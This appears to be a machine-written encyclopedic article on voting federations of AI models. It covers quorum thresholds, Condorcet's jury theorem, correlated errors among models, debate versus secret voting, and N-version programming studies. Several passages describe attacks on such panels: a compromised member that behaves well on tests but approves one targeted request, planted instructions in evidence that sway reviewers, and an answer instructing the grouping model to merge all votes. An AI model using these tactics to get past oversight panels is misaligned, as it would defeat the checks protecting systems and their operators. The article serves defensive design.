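# Voting federations of AI models: combining independently built models, correlated errors, and quorum rules that tolerate malicious members

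## What a voting federation of models is

A voting federation of AI models is a fixed set of models from different developers that all judge the same question, and a stated rule for combining their separate judgments into one decision. The system acts only when enough of the models agree. The idea draws on older work in the mathematics of juries, which began in eighteenth-century France, and in fault-tolerant computing, where several machines do the same job so that the working ones can outvote a faulty one. A federation makes most sense where a wrong decision would have serious consequences and no simple program can check whether the decision is correct.

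*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from a case much like this one. A company's AI agents manage its cloud servers. One agent asks to give a service account (a login that belongs to a program, not a person) write access to the production system, which the account could previously only read. The change takes effect only if a panel of seven language models, built by several developers, finds it safe.

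Each of the seven models, with its prompt and tools, is a *member* of the federation and casts one vote. The proposed change is the *candidate*. A program called the *collector* gathers and counts the votes. The federation accepts the candidate once the number of approvals reaches the *quorum threshold*, q. If the company sets q at five, the rule is "5 of 7".

Such a rule can fail in two ways. In a *false acceptance*, the federation approves a bad candidate, and the account might gain access to a part of the system that the company meant to keep separate. In a *false rejection*, it refuses a good candidate, and someone's legitimate work stalls. Under 5 of 7, a false acceptance takes five wrong approvals, whereas three members that wrongly reject or fail to answer are enough to block a safe change. A threshold of 7 of 7 would make false acceptances rarer, but any single member could then block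 a change. Where to set q depends on how much harm each error would do. An engineer can resubmit a refused request, but it may be impossible to restore data that a wrongly authorised program has deleted.

### Why a vote goes wrong

Members can make independent mistakes. For example, one might overlook a line in the access policy, while another might confuse the production system with a similarly named test system. Because these mistakes have unrelated causes, they seldom affect the same request. A federation can mostly guard against them by adding members and requiring more votes than a few mistaken members could supply.

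Adding members helps much less against *shared errors*, where several members follow all the rules and still reach the same wrong judgment. In He and Yu's example, every member logs in properly, receives the same request, signs its vote and answers on time. The quorum approves, and the change breaches the boundary around the company's control systems. They call a wrong judgment by a participant that obeys the protocol an "epistemic fault", and they list what the participants may have in common: weights or ancestry, training data, prompts, search sources, tools, evidence, or the provider that runs them. The studies of language models that they cite found errors overlapping in this way. An eighth member with the same weakness would also approve the change. The designer needs either members that fail on different cases, and has to test for that on requests with known answers, or a check that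 does not depend on any model's judgment. One such check is a program that tests, in a copy of the system, what the account could reach.

A *malicious* member may lie, stay silent, or coordinate with others. Computer scientists call a component *Byzantine* if it may do anything, whether because of sabotage or a malfunction. Suppose an intruder controls the service through which one of the seven models answers. That member can vote correctly on every test and on a thousand routine requests, then approve the one request the intruder cares about, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to the danger it poses. The usual remedy is to assume that up to f members are malicious, then choose the number of members and the voting threshold so that those f cannot force a decision, whatever they do.

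An attacker can also influence members that nobody has corrupted beforehand. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes this for models that review infrastructure changes. An attacker can plant instructions in the request or its attached evidence, both of which the reviewers have to read. Since all seven members read the same material, one planted sentence can sway several of them at once. The votes then look like a shared error despite the malicious intent, and a system designed to tolerate one malicious member may have four voting as the attacker wants.

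### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its modern form. A group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.
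- Independence: whether one voter is right carries no information about whether the others are.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1 as the group grows.

Suppose each voter is right with probability p = 0.8. All three voters in a group of three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. With five voters, the probabilities of five, four and three correct votes are 0.3277, 0.4096 and 0.2048, which add up to 0.942. For n voters, the probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

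| Voters | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.710 | 0.290 |

The last column shows why the theorem requires voters who are right more often than wrong. When each voter is usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter, and adding voters lowers accuracy further. Even a good model that judges nine out of ten access requests correctly may be wrong most of the time on one unusual kind of request. If the other members share that weakness, the federation will usually be wrong on those requests too.

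Independence is the harder assumption to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that secret voting is not enough to make votes independent. It stops voters from influencing one another, but they can still share common causes, such as evidence they have all read or a way of thinking they have all learned. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore more likely that the others are wrong too. A federation always has such a common cause, because its members must judge the same request on the same evidence for their votes to be added up.

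Suppose that one request in ten comes with evidence that misleads every member, and that on the other nine each member is right with probability 8/9, independently of the rest. Each member's overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, but the majority of seven is now right with probability 0.896, compared with 0.967 under the theorem. This is no better than the majority of three independent voters, and adding more members cannot raise it above 0.90.

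If the theorem is applied separately to the misleading and the ordinary requests, the votes in this example are independent within each type, but every member is incompetent on the misleading ones. The encyclopedia entry calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding more common causes fixed to make the votes independent also makes it more certain that most voters will err in some of the resulting situations. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that a huge group is infallible, but keeps the more modest conclusion that, under weaker assumptions about competence, larger groups tend to do better than smaller ones.

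Condorcet's result also concerns a bare majority, which treats false acceptances and false rejections alike. Requiring 5 of 7 votes to accept causes more false rejections but fewer false acceptances. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each error does, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### Voting, routing, synthesis and federated learning

Several other ways of using many models go by similar names. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, groups them by when the models are combined. Before any model answers, a program can route each query to the most suitable model. While the models are writing, a system can combine short stretches of their text and feed the result back to all of them. After they finish, it can use complete answers, either from all the models or from models consulted one after another to try to reduce cost. Voting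 is one of the methods that use complete answers from all the models.

Routing gives no protection against a wrong answer from the chosen model, because no other model receives the question. In the access case, a router would send the request to the model with the best record on security questions, and that model alone would decide. Routing may still be preferable if one model is much better than the others.

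In *synthesis*, a further model reads the separate answers and writes a merged one. The label "consensus" often hides this step. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Loganathan, 2025) proposes a group of different models that answer separately and a "reasoning agent" that consolidates their outputs and enforces safety rules on them. That agent may well produce a better text than any vote could, and an open question such as "how should we reorganise these access rights?" may yield no matching answers to count. But the agent can also adopt one model's answer when six others disagree with it, and a single faulty or hijacked agent controls the outcome, so the arithmetic of quorums doesn't apply to such a system.

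The models in a voting federation come from separate training runs and are combined only through voting. Federated learning, despite the similar name, is a way for several parties to train one model together, usually by sharing model updates while keeping their data local. Joint training would work against the purpose of a voting federation, because participants with the same weights make the same mistakes.

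### Where the idea stands

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, made the proposal in general terms. They start from the view that developers cannot make any single model fully reliable, and suggest treating AI modules the way a distributed system treats unreliable computers. Every module receives the same input, and each runs in isolation, so that a faulty one can influence the result only through its vote. To tolerate f faulty modules they take over the classical requirement of 3f + 1 in total: four modules for one fault, seven for two. The vote can run through a central voter or through messages among the modules themselves. Where answers are hard to compare, designers should reduce them to a common set, such as a list of high-level commands, or let one module propose and the others approve.

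deVadoss and Artzt take aerospace as their example. The Space Shuttle ran four flight computers in step, so that the others could outvote one that disagreed. All four used the same software, so one bug could have affected them all, and a fifth computer with independently written software stood by as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt want AI modules to differ in design, training data and supplier for the same reason. They acknowledge that tolerating even one fault takes about four times the computation, and that sending the same personal data to several models is hard to reconcile with the European rule that an organisation should process no more of it than it needs.

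The proposal is a detailed analogy with no experiments behind it, and it fits poorly where a model's mistaken judgment differs from a computer's malfunction. In one example, four modules in a self-driving car identify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. That is the right outcome if the lone module is broken, but a terrible one if it is the only module that saw correctly. In another example, about chat assistants, the system counts an answer that differs from the others as a fault. The single number f therefore has to cover malfunction, malice and honest dissent. deVadoss and Artzt warn that modules with a common bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and respond that voting should complement efforts to make each model sound. They don't say how many modules a common bias would affect, and the 3f + 1 formula is of no use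 without an estimate of that number.

Large companies have adopted the vocabulary, but so far with little actual voting. Google Research's *Framework for Multi-AI Orchestration via Task Arbitrage and Byzantine Consensus* (2026) is a defensive publication, which discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. It describes a program that splits a request into sub-tasks and routes each one to a model according to capability, cost and delay. High-risk tasks go to several different models at once through a "byzantine consensus layer", and if the outputs conflict, the models may debate before a separate judge model. The abstract specifies no threshold, and when the judge settles a dispute, the outcome depends on that one model.

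The AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026, at first only for subscribers to its Max plan. According to Mint, the user picks three models, each answers separately, and a synthesiser arranges the results in a table of agreements, differences and points that only one model raised. The user can also open each full answer. Nothing happens automatically when two or three models agree, so the system has no threshold or binding vote.

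Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with two features for Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot product. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and diverge (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). According to Microsoft's help page, the user decides whether to choose one report or combine them. With only two members, any disagreement would be a tie, so a majority vote would not be useful. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. In Microsoft's own test on 100 research tasks, graded by an OpenAI model, Critique raised factual accuracy by 2.58 points over the single-model version. This is some evidence that a second model catches errors, though Critique involves no vote.

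*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which He and Yu built for their OpenKedge infrastructure control software, lets the vote count decide. It sends each proposed change to models from different families, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Each model signs an approval or rejection tied to that exact request and its evidence. A separate gate checks the signatures and the voting rule before it lets the change through, so the company doesn't have to trust whoever collects the votes. Beyond a plain q-of-n count, the rule weights the votes, grows stricter as the possible damage increases, and gives some roles a veto. On held-out cases from a set of 500 scenarios, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3%, with a median latency of roughly 1.5 to 4 seconds per decision. The unsafe-approval rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers would probably need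 each other most.

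## Turning model outputs into votes that can be counted

A collector can add votes only if they concern the same answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to show every member the same candidate answer and ask them to approve or reject it, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* does. Alternatively, each member can write its own answer, but a person or program must then determine which answers mean the same thing.

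### One candidate or many answers

Votes on a fixed candidate are easier to count, but the members can't improve it. If a proposed access change is unsafe, the best they can do is block it, even if all seven could have written a safe version.

The candidate can also sway the members, especially if the proposer's argument comes with it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave models another model's response to read, with either the reasoning or the final answer removed. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect on the reader's preference. Members will therefore probably judge a candidate more independently if they receive the evidence without the proposer's argument.

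Agreement is also weaker evidence when only two votes are possible. Two members that get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong vote. If each had to name the permission that makes a request unsafe, two mistaken members might well name different ones, and the count would show that they disagree.

Some systems combine the two designs. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a study of how debating models reach decisions, each model writes a solution, then receives a numbered list of all the solutions and replies with one number. Those replies are easy to count. But if solutions 1 and 3 mean the same thing, their supporters may split between them, so the collector should still merge duplicates before sending out the list.

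### From free text to a count

Free-form answers can be compared only if the members answered the same question, so the collector should send every member identical wording and the same version of the evidence. If one member searches the web for itself, its answer may differ only because it read different material.

Suppose that a company's reporting account can read and write to a database called "orders", but only needs to read it. The account also reads a log store, which it does need. Seven members receive the account's list of permissions and the question "What access should we remove?" Five of them give what looks like the same correct answer:

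- "Revoke write on orders."
- "Make orders read-only for this account."
- "Drop the write grant on orders."
- "It should keep read access to orders but lose write access."
- "Remove its rights to insert, update and delete rows in orders."

Five of the seven models give the correct answer, each in different words, and the other two both reply "Remove access to the log store." A program that compares the texts character by character finds five answers with one vote each and one answer with two. The wrong answer has the most votes, and under a 5 of 7 rule the federation reaches no decision. Grouping the answers by meaning gives the correct answer five votes, which is enough to accept it.

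The fifth reply may not be equivalent to the others, because some databases have a separate right to truncate a table, which means emptying it with one command. If the account holds that right, removing the other three rights would still leave it able to destroy the data, and the correct group has only four votes. Nobody could tell this from the seven sentences alone, so whatever groups the replies needs the evidence as well.

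A standard form avoids much of this work. The collector can ask each member to name the database, the action and the exact rights, chosen from a list, and to put any explanation in a separate field. An ordinary program can then expand "write" into the individual rights the account holds, sort them and compare the results exactly. deVadoss and Artzt recommend this common set of commands.

When a member has to answer in free text, a further step must extract its answer. *Voting or Consensus?* prompts the model to remove explanations but leave the text of the solution unchanged. This restriction matters because rewording an answer can change its meaning.

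*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) suggests grouping open-ended answers by setting thresholds on measures such as the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or the number of edits that turn one answer into another. Such measures can group answers with opposite meanings, such as "revoke write on orders" and "do not revoke write on orders", which differ by only two words. A stricter test is whether each answer implies the other, given the question and evidence. "Revoke all access to orders" implies that the account loses write access, but "revoke write on orders" doesn't imply that it loses all access, so the two answers belong in separate groups.

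Numerical answers need a tolerance, and tolerances can produce inconsistent groups. If answers within five minutes of each other count as equal, 26 minutes matches 30 and 30 matches 34, but 26 doesn't match 34. The designer can require every pair in a group to match, but then has to decide in advance which group gets the middle answer.

A missing vote should count as a missing approval. Suppose a request needs approval from five of seven members, but four time out and two of the remaining three approve. The request fails, even though two thirds of the votes received are approvals. If the threshold were a share of the votes received, an attacker could push a request through by keeping offline the members likely to reject it.

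The collector should record whether each missing vote is due to a timeout, an unreadable reply or a member's statement that the evidence is insufficient. If four members approve and three time out, the collector has good reason to try those three again, but three rejections would be a real disagreement. Repeating the whole vote until it passes would be dangerous. If a bad candidate has a 2% chance of passing each time, independently, it has about an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

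Ties cause no difficulty when q is more than half of n and each member votes once, because two answers can't both reach the threshold. If the rule instead picks the answer with the most votes, a tie for first place should produce no decision, because picking one of the tied answers at random would make the system act on an answer with no more support than another.

### When correct members disagree

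Even perfect grouping can't produce agreement when correct members reach different answers. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when such programs make decisions by comparing finite-precision numbers, nobody can guarantee that they will all decide alike.

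A vote can fail even when none of the programs is faulty. For example, a specification might require a valve to open if the temperature exceeds 100 degrees. Two correct programs could calculate the temperature from the same sensor readings but perform the steps in a different order, and so round differently. If one gets 99.9999, it keeps the valve closed, while the other gets 100.0001 and opens it. A voter with a small tolerance would treat the two temperatures as equal, but it receives two opposite commands. Rounding to whole degrees first only moves the boundary, since 100.4999 becomes 100 and 100.5001 becomes 101.

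Language models have the same difficulty with much rougher quantities. Suppose a policy forbids any change that would interrupt a service for more than five minutes. Four members estimate 4.8 minutes and approve, and three estimate 5.2 minutes and reject. If approval takes five of the seven votes, the change fails, and the 4–3 split looks like a serious dispute about safety, although the estimates barely differ. The members could instead report their estimates, and a program could compare the median, 4.8, with the limit once. The designer might also send every case between four and six minutes to a person.

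Some questions have several correct answers that differ in substance. For example, the company could stop the reporting account from altering the orders database by revoking its write permission or by connecting it to a read-only copy. Pullum calls such answers "multiple correct results" in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* and lists the consistent comparison problem among their causes. A grouping program should keep these answers separate, but they then split the vote. The collector can ask a narrower question, or send the answers back to the members as a fixed list of candidates and let each member approve more than one.

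### Plurality and majority

An answer has a majority if more than half the members give it, and a plurality if more members give it than any other answer. With several possible answers, the correct one can win a plurality without a majority if the wrong votes are split among the others.

Suppose seven members are each right with probability 0.4, independently. Counting ties as no decision, the probability that the correct answer wins depends on where the wrong votes go:

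| Wrong votes | Correct answer wins a majority | Correct answer wins a plurality |
|---|---|---|
| All go to the same wrong answer | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| Spread evenly at random over three wrong answers | 0.290 | 0.483 |
| Never coincide | 0.290 | 0.841 |

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain plurality's advantage over majority by comparing the correct answer with one rival at a time. In their example, a voter choosing among four options picks the correct one with probability 0.5 and each wrong one with probability 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Among votes for either the correct option or one particular rival, the correct share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75, so the correct option leads each rival comfortably. The advantage shrinks if some wrong answers are more popular than others. It disappears if all the wrong votes go to one answer, which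 a common misconception or a misleading document might cause.

Plurality also produces more wrong decisions. In the middle row of the table, a plurality vote returns the correct answer 48% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and a tie otherwise. A majority vote is right 29% of the time, wrong 10% of the time, and gives no decision the other 61%. Plurality would suit a quiz, where a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one. A federation that guards a production system can usually tolerate making no decision, so it should require at least a majority.

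### Checking the program that groups the answers

If a language model groups or merges the answers, all the members' votes pass through it. arc42's *n version redundancy*, an entry in a catalogue of software design methods, warns that a faulty comparator corrupts every decision and recommends keeping it simple and verifying it separately. In the orders database example, one mistaken merge can turn four votes into five. If the grouping model wrongly completes a quorum for a bad answer in 1% of decisions, the false acceptance rate is at least 1%, however many members vote.

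A designer can test the grouping model on pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or different. The set should include many near misses, such as answers that differ by a "not", a unit or the scope of a permission. The designer should count false merges and false splits separately, because a false merge can make answers appear to reach a quorum when they don't, while a false split usually just blocks a good answer. If the model makes no false merges on 300 independent near misses, its true false-merge rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

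The grouping model should receive numbered answers and return only group labels. It doesn't need to be told which member wrote each answer, and shuffling the answers shows whether its groups depend on their order. A malicious member's answer may contain instructions to the grouping model, such as to merge everything, so the test set should include such attacks. For decisions with serious consequences, the collector can send the winning answer back to every member as a fixed candidate and count only the approvals. A member whose answer the grouping model put in the wrong group can then reject the candidate.

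### Whether members should see each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. Choi and colleagues tested how much this discussion adds to voting alone. They ran five copies of the same small model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with several forms of debate.

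| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting beats debate only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, the best form of debate averages 70.3% and voting 69.1%. Longer discussions didn't help. In the version where every copy reads all the others, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, which is below the average of a single model.

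Choi and colleagues also explain this mathematically. They model a member's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the member adds the answers it reads to these counts. Suppose a member starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, a belief of 0.6, and then reads the answer of one peer, which is right with probability 0.6. The member's belief rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so its expected belief is still 0.6. A process with this property is called a martingale. In this model, discussion changes individual members' beliefs but doesn't, on average, move them towards the truth.

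The argument assumes that members give right and wrong answers the same weight. If correct reasoning is more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, discussion should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. When Choi and colleagues stopped members from abandoning correct answers, debate easily beat voting, but a real federation doesn't know which answers are correct.

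In a larger follow-up published in October 2026, Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model debate questions on knowledge, morals and safety. They ran the experiment with three different models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. After three rounds, debate was more accurate than the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, though the 0.5-point gain could be due to chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition. After twelve rounds, the effective number of votes was only 1.02 to 1.07 with debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition.

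Discussion tends to win dissenters over, which is a particular problem for a federation with a high threshold because it relies on a few dissenters to block a bad candidate. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, when the copies began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, whether or not it was right.

There is a good case for discussion when members hold different evidence. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave each agent private clues that revealed the correct answer only when combined, which a vote without discussion can't do. In each round, agents posted a recommendation and could share one clue. The experimenters also asked each agent privately for its answer, to measure how often agents publicly sided with a majority they had disagreed with.

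Their model gives a condition under which a small correct minority can win over the rest. Let c be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, a the rate at which those agents come to accept the majority answer privately, and γ the net rate at which agents that speak openly move to the correct answer after meeting dissent. Each round multiplies the minority's size by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, so the minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this limit is 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of their dissent, the minority grows by 16% a round, and if they withhold 70%, it shrinks by 17%.

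Across nine language models, discussion helped less as the rate of withheld dissent rose above the critical rate, and telling the models to answer honestly reduced withholding. The pattern also appeared on two of three outside benchmarks. Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent, but they adopted the majority view more readily and mostly shared clues that supported their own answer. Each team again consisted of copies of one model, so the size of these effects in a federation of models from different developers is uncertain.

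Debate among dissimilar agents has so far shown a small gain at best. *HCP-MAD* (2026) proposes such a system and reports a score of 54.04% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority vote of independent agents. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, where the difference would be three questions.

A secret first vote is therefore the better default. If members hold different evidence, the collector can pool the facts before the vote without passing on anyone's conclusion, although a misleading document then reaches every member. Discussion is most useful after a failed vote, when a dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. But it also gives a malicious member a chance to persuade the rest, and members who agree afterward no longer do so independently. If the discussion turns up a new fact or a better candidate, the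 collector can add it to the file and hold another secret vote in new sessions of the same models, which, unlike human jurors, will have no memory of the debate.

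## How often different models make the same mistake

A federation of different models is worthwhile only if its members tend to fail on different questions. N-version programming assumes the same of separately written programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with human programmers and rejected it. Other researchers have since found correlated failures in language models too.

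### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a small anti-missile program. It had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They also gave everyone the same function for comparing numbers, to reduce the chance that rounding would make correct programs disagree. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

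Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on only about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

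The overlap occurred even between versions written at different universities. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these.

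Voting still helped. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on about one in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis, an originator of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published studies, and that nobody had shown that better testing removes shared faults in particular. They also pointed to a NASA study that one of the critics had worked on. It tested 20 programs from four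 universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures weren't independent.

The critics also objected to the use of students, though their own experiments had used students. In the Virginia and Irvine experiment, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. The programs were small and all followed a single specification, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, still called the matter "a debatable topic" in a later paper, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

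The critics argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions produce similar errors, so versions that fail in different ways shouldn't count as a failure of the whole system. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no output when it needs one. The critics' objection is stronger for a federation than it was for flight software, because a federation can often safely make no decision. If its members write their own answers, wrong answers that differ lead at worst to a false rejection.

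### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is p² + Var(θ), where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, so that Var(θ) is zero.

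The same formula applies to models. Suppose two members are each wrong on 10% of requests. If all requests are equally hard, both members are wrong on 0.1² = 1% of them. Suppose instead that no model gets the easiest 80% of requests wrong, and each model is wrong with probability 0.5 on the other 20%. Each member is still wrong on 10% of requests overall, but both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%. Voting doesn't help in this case, because a majority of any odd number of members is wrong half the time on the hard requests, so the federation is also wrong on 10% of all requests.

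Eckhardt and Lee worked through several invented distributions of difficulty, since nobody had measured a real one. In one of them, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. A vote among five versions makes failures roughly 100 times rarer, whereas independent failures would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. If some inputs cause more than half of all programmers' versions to fail, a large group can fail more often than a single version.

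A follow-up, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to versions written by different methods and shows that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the probability that both versions fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is small if different inputs are hard for the two methods. It can even be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This is the mathematical case for choosing members from different developers, but it depends on different questions being hard for those developers' models.

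### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once and were written by different agent software, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

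Most of the failures came from two conditions that require the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many agents calculated the circle through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, which means much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

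*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. A problem counted as solved only if the program, or the majority of a group of programs, passed every test. Voting among five programs raised the proportion solved from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have brought, and groups of five achieved 44%, but groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. Switching to another model helped much more than switching the programming language or the style of prompt.

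Nogueira and colleagues calculate the independent case as if all the tests for a problem were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that programs by unrelated authors would also fall short of that standard, so what the models have in common doesn't explain all of the missing 56%. The advantage of mixed groups over single-model groups is better evidence about the models themselves, because both kinds of group faced the same tests.

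### The same wrong answer

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this on two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

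Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the rate of chance agreement to 12.7%. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with one feature of a pair of models while the others stay fixed.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
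|---|---|---|
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Observed average over all pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Change if the models share a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if they share a base architecture | +7.6 points | not estimated |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy matters much more than a shared developer to how often two models make the same mistake. A federation would naturally recruit the most accurate models from several companies, and those models' mistakes coincide most. Some pairs also shared far more mistakes than one would expect from the table. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

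Comparing the overlap with the chance rate probably makes it look larger than it is, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that one wrong option attracts 75% of the models that err, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two of these models that choose independently will agree with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59, which is almost the same as the Helm average. A tempting option could account for most of the agreement on Helm without any other link between the models, but it couldn't easily explain why models from the same developer agree more than others of similar accuracy.

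The third dataset had no answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, so Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. It was higher for more accurate models, while the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero. Since suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, some of this correlation may not reflect mistakes. For example, if all the models gave more weight to formal qualifications than the human raters did, the difference would count as a shared error.

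### Correcting for chance agreement

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree most of the time by being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

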